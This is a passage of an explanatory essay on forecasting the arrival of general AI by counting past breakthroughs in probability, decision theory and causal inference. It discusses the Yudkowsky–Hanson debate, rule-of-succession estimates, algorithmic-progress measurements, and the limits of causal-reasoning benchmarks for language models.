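Greenblatt also expects the rate of trend-breaking breakthroughs to fall as the field grows, because when thousands of people contribute improvements, overall progress becomes steadier and any single idea is less likely to stand out. He says this argument might fail if a few ideas are worth far more than all the others. Otherwise, AI could improve faster every year even as trend-breaking breakthroughs become rarer. Alexander, by contrast, expects more researchers to bring the next paradigm sooner.

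## Two views that reject the count

The forecasters discussed so far disagree about how many breakthroughs are missing and how often they arrive, but they all treat the rate as worth estimating. Yudkowsky doesn't, because he thinks deep insights will decide when general AI arrives and nobody can predict when people will have them. Others, including Hanson in most of his writing, think AI advances mainly through computing power and many small improvements, so to them a count of large theoretical breakthroughs measures the wrong thing.

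### Yudkowsky's objection to dates

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly about architecture, meaning the basic design of a mind, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. His prime example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a kind of probability network that Pearl described in 1988. A machine that uses one can look for causes and effects in whatever it observes, so programmers don't have to enter every fact about the world. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't yet argued much for this view. A few days earlier, he had still been trying to work out the reasons for his belief about how much of AI comes down to large insights.

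Someone who believes this might count past insights of that size to project when the next one will come. But Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that nobody can calculate such a date. The essay, mostly an imagined dialogue with earlier forecasters, criticizes forecasts that compare computers with brains or with evolution, including Cotra's. It doesn't discuss counts of breakthroughs, but its argument applies to them at least as well.

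In Yudkowsky's account, the date depends on three things. In symbols that he doesn't use himself, let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) what people know by then about how to make a mind, and R(K) the computing power that people with that knowledge would need. General AI becomes possible in the first year when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters have decades of data on H. K is much harder to quantify, and people know almost nothing about R.

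A history of breakthroughs gives at best a few points on K. Suppose today's computers fall short of the required computing power by a factor of a billion, and computing power doubles every year. If the next breakthrough cuts the requirement tenfold, hardware will take another 27 years to catch up. If it cuts the requirement a millionfold, hardware will take only 10. A forecaster who knew the exact date of that breakthrough but not its size could therefore still be wrong by 17 years.

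Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of this law couldn't date the disaster without knowing the current minimum. Similarly, a forecaster who knows the rate of breakthroughs can't date advanced AI without knowing how many more are needed.

Yudkowsky also thinks a base rate must come from cases similar to the one being predicted. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict general AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. In his view, comparing the brain's computation with a machine's seems more sensible only because people know less about how either would use computation. Forecasters who use breakthrough counts make a similar comparison when they assume the missing ideas are about as hard to find as Kolmogorov's axioms were. Nobody can check that assumption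 without knowing what those ideas are.

Yudkowsky does think people can predict that general AI will come eventually. People also foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons, but two years before each arrived, some still said it was fifty years away. Others had expected them decades too early.

His main example of a failed date is weaker. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations per second by 2010, and they did so in 2008. According to the essay, Moravec also expected human-level AI around 2010, which would make him right about computing speed but wrong about AI. Readers objected that he seems to have meant some time between 2010 and 2030, and one pointed to a passage about human-level machines within 40 years, or by 2028. Hassabis now expects general AI within two to three years, so Moravec's forecast could still prove right.

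Yudkowsky has also made a failed forecast. In 1999, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* includes this forecast, but Yudkowsky refuses to treat it as evidence that nobody else could do better.

### Estimates that people make by default

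In the essay, Yudkowsky argues that a badly derived number doesn't become a base rate just because it is the only one available. He is answering a fictional critic called Humbali, who insists that Yudkowsky must quantify his uncertainty and should centre it on Moravec's figure for lack of anything better. The same answer applies to the objection that planners need a date anyway.

He seems right about the number, but people still have to act. Yudkowsky himself, discussing a different subject in 2008, quoted the AI researcher Peter Norvig: "Refusing to bet is like refusing to allow time to pass." Suppose a ten-year safety project would achieve three times as much as a quick one, but would be worthless if general AI arrived before it finished. Choosing the long project makes sense only if the chance of general AI within ten years is below two thirds. A research director who calls the timing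 unknowable and then funds the long project is still betting that the chance is below two thirds.

This shows that planners can't avoid making an estimate, but not that they should make it by counting breakthroughs, so Yudkowsky could accept the point without giving up his objection. He does make rough estimates himself. Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's account of the dispute, notes that Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than this and had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. But other people can't easily check an estimate that comes from general judgement, or learn from it when it fails.

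The forecast he attacked has also done fairly well so far. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a reading of Alexander's later review, says Cotra's report "nailed the scaling hypothesis" and predicted the current AI boom. Cotra did this largely by extrapolating computing power, the only one of the three quantities with a good graph. That graph was more useful, at least for a few years, than Yudkowsky's argument suggested.

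### Hanson on the size of insights

Hanson questioned how much any single insight could achieve. In 2008 he imagined a series of twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping it find the next. Together they would improve the system about a millionfold. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the rest of the world, so Yudkowsky's scenario needed many more insights or much more powerful ones. He saw AI research as mostly variations on a few old designs.

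The two debated again in 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. In his summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson says the main question is "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He gives several reasons to think powerful ones are rare. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers usually recognise new designs as rearrangements of earlier ones. And most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

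During the debate, Hanson cited locomotives, which became faster and more efficient through many small steps. Yudkowsky accepted that small gains matter, but expected them to follow a few very large insights. He pointed to science, where people found one core method and then quickly developed special skills for chemistry, biology and other fields. Hanson replied that people had probably tried something similar many times before, but in communities too small for it to work.

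They also disagreed about what intelligence is. Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine whose particular design produces a particular result. Hanson compared it to whatever makes New York a good city, which is spread across thousands of small things.

The two could agree that insights vary enormously in size and still disagree about whether to count the large ones. Hanson expected the sizes to follow a power law, with many small insights and a few large ones. If they followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, for example, the largest 1% of insights would supply 10% of the total value, so a list of only those breakthroughs would omit 90% of it. With an exponent of 1.1, the same list would capture about 66%.

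### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that scaling matters more than ideas is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge, such as chess strategy or how people form speech sounds, into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. In chess the winning method was very deep search, and in Go it was search combined with learning from self-play.

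Some readers of Sutton's argument conclude that computing power matters and clever algorithms don't. If they are right, we can learn little from the dates of Savage's axioms or Pearl's rules about when general AI will arrive. Benson-Tilsen replies that this conclusion doesn't follow, because someone still has to invent the general methods. Search and learning are ideas, and many ways of implementing them stop improving long before the computing power runs out. He thinks researchers are as short of ideas as ever, but need more general ones than before.

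How much credit ideas deserve depends partly on what one measures. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman argued that computing power had driven more of the progress in AI than human effort, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and effort by only a few. He added that much new software simply adapts to new hardware. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, asked whether any sane amount of extra computing power would let a traditional search program match AlphaGo, or an early scripted chatbot match GPT-3.

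Paul Christiano answered with the example of chess programs. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But software matters more if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, because the 1995 program would hardly reach that level on any computer.

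### Whether language models settled it

After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, people revisited the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky to see who had been right. One detailed review slightly favored Hanson. Yudkowsky had guessed that a computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's, but nearly every major advance of the following decade relied on a rapid increase in computing power. AI designs also became more alike, as Hanson had expected, so different teams could use each other's improvements. However, Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which modern AI has far surpassed.

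The reviewer also leaned towards Hanson on the size of insights, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. A reader disagreed, arguing that the transformer's main idea was very simple and that most of the difference between the two models was extra computing and the engineering needed to use it. The reader bet that someone would match GPT-4 within two or three years using very simple code.

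Yudkowsky thinks language models support his view, since one fairly simple design handles an enormous range of tasks. He says he argued in the debate that designs would generalise in this way, and that they have turned out to generalise even more than he claimed. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he regrets not stressing that his claims were lower bounds. The reviewer searched the debate for the specific prediction about generalisation and couldn't find it.

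Both views have some support, because they describe different features of the same systems. The transformer is a compact idea, as Yudkowsky would expect. It became useful through huge amounts of computing, a large share of everything people have written, and many refinements, which is closer to what Hanson described. Neither said in advance what share of the progress would come from large insights, so nobody can judge that part of the debate from the text alone.

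### How much came from a few large innovations

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure that share. They started from an earlier estimate that, because of better algorithms, training a language model to a given level of performance took 1/22,000 as much computing in 2023 as in 2012.

They first took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements increased the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

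Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold for an easy target to 29-fold for a harder one. They extended that pattern to 2023 computing budgets and added a few estimates from other research. The table calculates the shares using logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the progress explained |
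|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other innovations included | 2.6 times | 12% |

These figures favour Yudkowsky's picture, since one advance supplied most of the progress. But the second-largest gain in efficiency came from a correction that was hardly a deep insight and would never appear on a list with the work of Bayes and Kolmogorov. A 2020 study had advised developers to put too much of their computing into larger models and too little into more data, partly because its experiments were small, and a 2022 study corrected that advice.

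The result depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and leading models have many thousands of times more. The reconstructed gains multiply to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. That gap might come from many small innovations or from better data, which the experiments did not test. Even if small innovations explain all of it, the two large changes would supply about 72% of the total. The study also stops at 2023, so it omits reasoning models, though Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that these were equivalent to using about ten times as much computing for training.

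Their finding makes breakthroughs harder to date and rank. On a small computer, the transformer was a useful improvement, by a factor of about eight. That factor grew into the hundreds as companies bought larger computers, which made the transformer a breakthrough. An idea's importance may therefore depend on resources that arrive years later, and researchers could already have published a very important idea that looks unimpressive at the scale they can afford.

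A single discovery can also look like steady progress. A series of ever larger transformers of one modern design becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all after an initial doubling when measured against ordinary transformers. The yearly gains come entirely from larger computing budgets, which grew about fourfold a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has mostly favoured large systems, but suggests that this may be because developers had growing computing power and looked for ideas that suited it. If computing power stopped growing, they might find more ideas that work well at small scale, as university researchers already do to some extent. The historical record would then depend partly on which ideas developers looked for.

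### What successful trends leave open

Progress on several benchmarks has been regular enough for forecasters to predict it fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for 2025 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The starting score was 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 model included. Forecasters did less well on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the median was 13 points too low, and on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where it was 20 points too low. Outsiders can't tell from the scores whether the gains came from one new idea or hundreds of small ones, and companies publish too little about their methods to settle it.

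Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to AI progress. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years earlier an OpenAI model scored 55% on a set of school problems, just below a group of children aged 9 to 12. Scores have risen rapidly since then, partly because answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes. Having clear answers also makes a subject good for benchmarks. Measured trends are therefore likely to be steepest where current training methods work best, but general AI also has to do work that cannot be marked automatically.

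There is some evidence of such a gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI and finds that the tasks it can complete are much shorter than benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends predicted. The comparison largely leaves out Anthropic, another leading developer, because Naam had little comparable data from it.

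Hanson still doubts that success in a few subjects will spread to the rest. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, from late 2026, he bets that an AI brilliant at mathematics and coding would not quickly learn most other jobs, and that even explosive progress in those two subjects would take decades to change most of the economy. As evidence, he notes that total pay for programmers has not risen noticeably, although economists would expect it to if AI made programmers much more productive. One reader replied that coding agents had been obviously useful for only about a year, and that companies had not yet been through a full round of hiring plans.

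Even in areas that benchmarks cover well, a trend continues only if its causes do. Without the switch to the transformer, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2012 to 2023 would shrink from about 3,360-fold to about tenfold. Anyone who extends that trend assumes either that companies can keep enlarging their computers fast enough to get more out of the transformer, or that someone will find another idea about as good.

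## What a short, hand-picked list can say about a rate

Anyone who counts breakthroughs despite Yudkowsky's and Hanson's objections has few dates to work with, since the strict list has only six in nearly four centuries. Whoever compiles such a list also already knows which ideas succeeded. The calculations below use the strict list and are only illustrations.

### Six events in 372 years

Six breakthroughs in the 372 years from 1654 to 2026 average one per 62 years, but the same underlying rate could easily have produced four or nine by chance. Under the constant-rate model, the number of breakthroughs follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of six gives a 95% interval from one per 169 years to one per 28 years. At the slow end, six or more breakthroughs would arrive in 372 years only about 2.5% of the time, and at the fast end, six or fewer would arrive about as rarely. If a single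 breakthrough is missing, the chance of getting it within 20 years is 11% at the slow end and about half at the fast end.

Even one breakthrough per 62 years is slightly too fast, because the period starts with a breakthrough, Pascal and Fermat's letters, so the count is certain to be at least one. Leaving the letters out gives five breakthroughs in 372 years, or one per 74 years, with an interval from one per 32 years to one per 229.

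A longer list narrows the range. The full list's fifteen advances give a rate of one per 25 years, with an interval from 15 to 44 years, so the two ends differ by a factor of three instead of six. But a forecaster who uses the longer list also has to count smaller missing ideas. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 100 events, which would mean counting fairly minor papers.

Still, six dates are enough to rule out some rates. A constant rate of one such breakthrough per decade would have produced about 37 since 1654, and chance could not plausibly explain a shortfall that large.

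### Where to start counting

Laplace's rule of succession is the usual way to turn a record into a probability. After S successes in T trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the rule gives inconsistent answers when it is unclear what counts as a trial. In the paper's example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade, while one who treats each year as a trial gets 52%.

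They solve this by choosing starting beliefs about the rate that stay the same whether one measures time in years or months. That requires a probability density proportional to 1/rate. After n events in T years, the density for a rate r becomes proportional to r^(n−1) × e^(−rT). Averaging over those beliefs gives the same kind of Pareto distribution as before, but now with the number of events as the exponent:

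P(wait > t) = (T/(T + t))^n

When n is 1, this is Lindy's law, so using the law means relying on a single event and how long ago it happened.

Sevilla and Erdil would leave out an event that opens the period, for the reason given above. They would also add an imaginary event, because without it the formula would give someone who knows of only one breakthrough a 100% chance of never seeing another. The two adjustments cancel, so n is six for the strict list counted from 1654. They acknowledge that the imaginary event makes the formula predict the next breakthrough too soon when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

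| Counting from | n | Median wait from 2026 | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1654, Pascal and Fermat | 6 | 46 years | 27% |
| 1763, Bayes | 5 | 39 years | 31% |
| 1933, Kolmogorov | 4 | 18 years | 54% |
| 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern | 3 | 21 years | 48% |
| 1954, Savage | 2 | 30 years | 39% |
| 1988, Pearl | 1 | 38 years | 34% |

Starting in 1933 gives the shortest wait of the six, less than half the wait from 1654. Without the imaginary event, the median would be 24 years for the 1933 start and 55 years for the 1654 start. A forecaster who counted Kolmogorov and also added the imaginary event would use n = 5 from 1933 and get 14 years, which is too short.

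In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Tom Davidson thinks the clock should start when the event became much more likely. For example, the years before a skyscraper existed shouldn't count when estimating the chance that it will collapse. Breakthroughs may have become much more likely once universities employed large numbers of mathematicians and statisticians, which would support starting in 1900 at least as much as in 1933. Because 1900 isn't the date of a breakthrough, all four breakthroughs since then count, and adding the imaginary one makes five. The median wait is then 19 years, so the short wait doesn't depend on starting the clock at Kolmogorov's book.

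If no date stands out, Davidson recommends trying several and averaging the results. Averaging the six rows of the table gives a 39% chance within 20 years and a median of about 30 years.

The last row is the hardest to defend, because it leaves out everything before 1988. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, criticises forecasting from age alone, as Gott did for the Berlin Wall. By Gott's rule, a 50-year-old woman has a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves concludes that the rule is justified only when the forecaster knows of no relevant time scale. A list of breakthroughs provides one, since the earlier gaps ran from 10 to 170 years. However, dropping the last row hardly changes the average, and the median only falls to 29 years.

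The starting date matters much less when the record is long and steady. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of a great earthquake in Chile before 2030 as 52% using only the date of the last one, 62% using the last three and 56% using the last fourteen, which go back to 1906. The estimates for breakthroughs vary more, which may mean that the rate of breakthroughs has changed. If it had been constant since 1654, each of the five later breakthroughs would have had a 34% chance of falling after 1900, and the chance of at least four falling after 1900 would be about 5%. This is some evidence that the rate rose, but it comes from only five dates.

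### Breakthroughs that shrink

The formula treats all breakthroughs as equally large. The commenter under *Question 5* who imagined discoveries arriving ever faster, each adding half as much knowledge as the last, called the pattern "Zeno's breakthrough". The waits of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up without limit, but the gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on always total less than 2. By time 10 there would have been more than 12,000 discoveries, with total knowledge still just under 2. If general AI needs 1.9 units, it arrives with the fifth discovery, at about time 2.3. If it needs 2 or more, it never arrives.

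Berg called this a very interesting counterexample, but doubted that an eighth or a sixteenth of a unit is a breakthrough in his sense. If the threshold were fixed at an eighth of a unit, for example, the list would end at the fourth discovery and nobody would keep reporting acceleration.

The commenter agreed that this happens eventually, but said that was part of the point. Until then, a list that records only whether something was a breakthrough doesn't show the warning sign that breakthroughs are getting smaller.

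The commenter seems right, and a gentler version of the example is more worrying. Suppose each discovery is only 1% smaller than the last. For roughly the first hundred discoveries, knowledge accumulates faster and faster, because the waits between discoveries shrink more quickly than the discoveries do. After that, knowledge accumulates more slowly, even though breakthroughs keep coming more often. By the hundredth discovery, people already have about 63% of all the knowledge the process can produce. A forecaster could correctly date all hundred discoveries, find a real acceleration, and still be wrong about what comes next.

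The obvious remedy is to record each breakthrough's size as well as its date. Gundlach and colleagues could do this for language models by measuring how much computing each improvement saved. It's hard to imagine a similar measure for comparing Kolmogorov's axioms with Pearl's networks.

### What hindsight does to the list

People compile these lists from what is in textbooks and encyclopedias. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) starts instead from problems, including unsolved ones. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded the date of each conjecture and of its resolution, if it had one. It updated the list in 2020. An unsolved conjecture still counts in such an analysis, because its age is the minimum time it could take to resolve.

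How long the conjectures stayed open closely fits a constant rate of resolution with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, any particular conjecture would have about an 11% chance of being settled within 20 years. These data predate the recent proofs by AI, so the figure describes how fast people worked without AI.

AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort the result, which applies only to conjectures that people remember as notable. A conjecture proved within a year may never become famous, which would make the half-life too long. But people may forget old unsolved problems, which would make it too short.

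A list of breakthroughs leaves out the failures, which a list of problems would at least include. Forecasters chose probability, decision theory and causal inference partly because people succeeded there. Suppose scholars in 1654 had hoped for exact theories of four subjects and their successors found a theory of only one. The successful subject's rate would then be four times what those scholars should have expected for a subject picked in advance. Anyone who names a missing piece of general AI today is in the same position, since nobody knows whether a compact theory of it exists.

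Slow recognition, as with Bayes and Wright, has the opposite effect. If recognition always took 30 years, nothing since 1996 could be on the list yet. The record from 1933 would then contain four breakthroughs in 63 usable years instead of 93, and the median wait would fall from 18 years to 12. At that rate, about two breakthroughs made since 1996 might still be unrecognized. For the record from 1654, the same correction lowers the median only from 46 years to 42. The correction therefore matters most to people who rely on the recent record, who also tend to have the shortest timelines.

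We can't assume these corrections cancel out, because nobody knows how large either one is. A historian could estimate the delay by comparing old textbooks with new ones. It would be much harder to estimate how many hoped-for theories never appeared, because those leave fewer records.

### Breakthroughs that arrive together

The constant-rate model assumes that one breakthrough doesn't affect when the next arrives. That is false for some entries, such as Savage's, which built on three others from the full list. A reader of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* similarly objected that improving technology presumably makes general AI more likely each year.

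The Erlang formula still holds even if each idea can come only after the one before it, as long as every wait has the same average length. It fails when one advance speeds up the next, or when an outside cause, such as a new kind of computer, produces several at once. Three of the six strict entries came between 1933 and 1954, after a gap of 170 years.

Economists have looked for clusters of this kind in technology because Joseph Schumpeter's followers thought that bunches of basic innovations drive long waves of growth. In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) combined earlier lists of innovations into a new series and tested several precise definitions of clustering. They found support only for the weakest definition, overdispersion, which means that the counts vary more than they would at a constant rate.

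By contrast, *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005) reports signs of cycles lasting 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years in annual counts from 1764 to 1976. The longest could repeat only about three and a half times in that period, and a model with five cycles has many chances to fit an accidental pattern, so overdispersion is a safer conclusion than cycles. Both papers also cover practical innovations, which may behave differently from mathematical theories.

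Clustering doesn't simply delay a forecast. If breakthroughs come in bursts of three, with an average of 54 years between bursts, the long-run rate is one per 18 years, the same as if they came singly every 18 years on average.

| Chance within 20 years | Arriving singly | Arriving in threes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one breakthrough | 67% | 31% |
| At least three breakthroughs | 10% | 31% |

Learning that breakthroughs cluster should therefore make people less optimistic if they think one is missing, and more optimistic if they think three are.

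Clustering also leaves fewer independent events from which to estimate a rate. If the three breakthroughs from 1933 to 1954 were one burst, the strict list contains four independent events, and the 95% interval for their rate runs from one per 36 years to one per 341 years.

A forecaster can allow for some changes in the rate. Ord considers a chance of success that rises at an unknown speed during the wait. If it rises in proportion to the time already waited, then after a long wait of *a* years, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is roughly (*a*/(*a* + *t*))². For the 38 years since Pearl's book, this gives a median of about 16 more years, compared with 38 under Lindy's law. But the forecaster needs some reason to think the chance rises, and the single wait since 1988 isn't enough evidence of that.

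### How many are missing

Even with better dates, a forecaster would still have to guess how many breakthroughs general AI needs. The table gives the median wait for different numbers of breakthroughs, using the centre and both ends of the Poisson interval for the strict list.

| Breakthroughs missing | One per 28 years | One per 62 years | One per 169 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 years | 43 years | 117 years |
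| 3 | 75 years | 166 years | 452 years |
| 10 | 270 years | 600 years | 1,630 years |
| 30 | 830 years | 1,840 years | 5,010 years |

Suppose a forecaster thinks that anywhere from one to 30 breakthroughs are still missing. That range is wide, but the commenter who suggested 20 to 100 would call its upper end low. Even if the forecaster knew that the rate was exactly one per 62 years, the median wait could be anything from 43 to 1,840 years. If the forecaster instead knew that exactly three breakthroughs were missing, but was as uncertain about the rate as before, the median wait would be between 75 and 452 years. Knowing the number missing would therefore help far more than knowing the rate, but a list of past breakthroughs gives almost no information about that number.

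However, for someone who thinks one or two breakthroughs are missing, as Hassabis did in 2025, uncertainty about the rate matters more than uncertainty about the number. At one breakthrough per 62 years, the median wait is 43 years for one breakthrough and 104 years for two. Uncertainty about the rate gives a wider range for a single breakthrough, with medians from 19 to 117 years.

Some forecasters also think that no more breakthroughs might be needed. Suppose one of them gives a 30% chance that scaling alone is enough and 70% that three more breakthroughs are necessary. At a rate of one per 62 years, the chance of getting all three within 20 years is about 0.4%, so almost all of the probability this forecaster gives to general AI by then comes from the case where scaling is enough.

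## What current AI took from these theories

The history of probability, decision theory and causal inference can help predict when general AI will arrive only if general AI needs advances of that kind. One way to find out is to check which of those advances the builders of today's language models used.

### Probability

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the network to make that word more likely. The penalty for each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 1/8 after "the cat sat on the", the penalty is 3 bits. At a probability of 1/2 it would be 1 bit. Over N words, the program tries to minimise the average penalty,

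L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. Minimising L therefore means finding the network that makes the training text most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, a method Ronald Fisher had named and developed by 1922. The formula is also part of information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, because L is the number of bits per word needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. Shannon also generated sentences by choosing each word according to how often it followed the one before.

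The full list of fifteen advances includes neither maximum likelihood nor information theory. It does include Bernoulli's law of large numbers, which explains why a random batch of text gives a fair estimate of the average penalty. The later advances on the list matter less. With a finite vocabulary, the probabilities only have to be non-negative and add up to 1, which mathematicians knew long before Kolmogorov. Ordinary training also settles on one set of connection strengths, whereas a strictly Bayesian method would keep a probability for every possible set.

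Some researchers now describe language models as rough approximations to Solomonoff's method, since both predict well by finding compact patterns. They may be right, but engineers didn't need that description to build the models.

### Decision theory

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward on average. Pascal and Fermat calculated the same kind of average for their interrupted game. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to break a long series of decisions into single steps:

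V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the situation that follows. The number γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Pascal's solution has the same form but no choice of action. He valued the leader's position at the average of 64 and 32 coins. Q-learning finds such values by trial and error, and DeepMind used it in 2013 for a program that learned to play Atari video games.

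Training for language models often doesn't use the Bellman equation. In one common method, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

When no program can check the answers, developers ask people which of two they prefer. They usually assume a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and

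P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

People choose A half the time if the two scores are equal, 73% of the time if A's score is 1 higher, and 88% of the time if it is 2 higher. Developers train a second network to produce the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable, which is maximum likelihood again. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

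Bradley and Terry measured the strength of a preference by how consistently people choose one thing over another, an approach from the statistics of taste tests and tournaments. Ramsey's method looks similar, but it used the gambles a person would accept.

Savage's theorem is mostly useful once an AI system exists. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an observer could use the theorem to work out an agent's goals and beliefs from its behaviour. That might help people understand an AI system, but it doesn't tell them how to build one.

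### What came from elsewhere

Several decisive steps came from outside all three fields. Backpropagation is an application of the chain rule from calculus. Graphics processors, designed for video games, can do the necessary multiplications in parallel. The network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 ran on two of them. The transformer calculates how relevant each word is to the others. It can process all the words of a training text at once, so it makes good use of those processors.

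| Part of a current language model | Main source | On the full list? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on average reward | Expected value, 1654 | Yes |
| Learning from random samples of text | Law of large numbers, 1713 | Yes |
| Fitting the network to text | Maximum likelihood, 1922 | No |
| Measuring errors in bits | Information theory, 1948 | No |
| Learning from people's comparisons | Bradley and Terry, 1952 | No |
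| Adjusting the connections | Backpropagation, widely known from 1986 | No |
| Combining information across a text | Transformer, 2017 | No |

Both entries from the list date from before 1720. Probability and statistics contributed a great deal to current AI, but mostly through work that the list leaves out.

The table leaves out some indirect influence. Pearl's 1988 book helped make probability respectable in AI. In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues helped revive deep learning with "deep belief nets", which drew partly on networks like Pearl's. Engineers soon dropped that technique, but the field might have recovered more slowly without it.

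### Pearl's argument about machine learning

The training described above uses none of the causal methods on the list, from Wright's diagrams to Pearl's rules for interventions. Pearl (2018) argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that machines trained without such methods would not reach human-level intelligence.

Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation. Association covers what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. Intervention covers what will happen if someone acts. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Information from one level is generally not enough to answer questions from a higher one.

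Suppose a survey of 100 people finds that 40 of the 50 who exercise sleep well (80%), compared with 10 of the 50 who don't (20%). If exercise alone explains the difference, getting everyone to exercise would raise the share of good sleepers from 50% to 80%. If instead good sleep gives people the energy to exercise, the share would stay at 50%. Both explanations fit the survey perfectly, and surveying a million people wouldn't show which is right.

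Suppose a randomised experiment confirms that 80% of people sleep well with exercise and 20% without it. Ann exercised and slept well, and we want to know the chance that she would have slept well without exercise. If exercise never harms anyone's sleep, 20 people in 100 sleep well either way and 60 do so only with exercise, so the chance is 20 out of 80, or 25%. But the experiment would give the same result if exercise helped 80 people in 100 and kept the other 20 awake. The chance would then be zero, because everyone who slept well with exercise would have slept badly without it.

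Pearl concluded that machines that learn only from observed data can't answer questions about actions they haven't encountered. He included deep learning systems, however good their predictions.

His mathematics is right, but it doesn't quite fit language models. Their training text includes experimental results and people's explanations of causes, so a model can learn something from a medical article that a survey could never show. AI agents also act and observe the results. People still disagree about whether the models learn how causes work or, as critics put it, parrot causal statements from the text.

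### Tests of causal reasoning

Many researchers have used CLadder, a collection of yes-or-no questions on all three levels that a program generates from causal diagrams. The examples in *CRAwDAD* (2025) include whether students who drink more coffee get better test scores, and whether making them drink it before an exam would raise their scores. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions with the same program. GPT-4 answered 71% correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly when allowed to reason first.

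Clarke and colleagues then showed that the score proves little. For many questions, comparing the first two probabilities in the text gives the answer. A simple statistical classifier, trained on features such as the length of the question and which number is larger, scored 87%. When they deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points. Even without the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned CLadder's quirks from copies of it in their training data.

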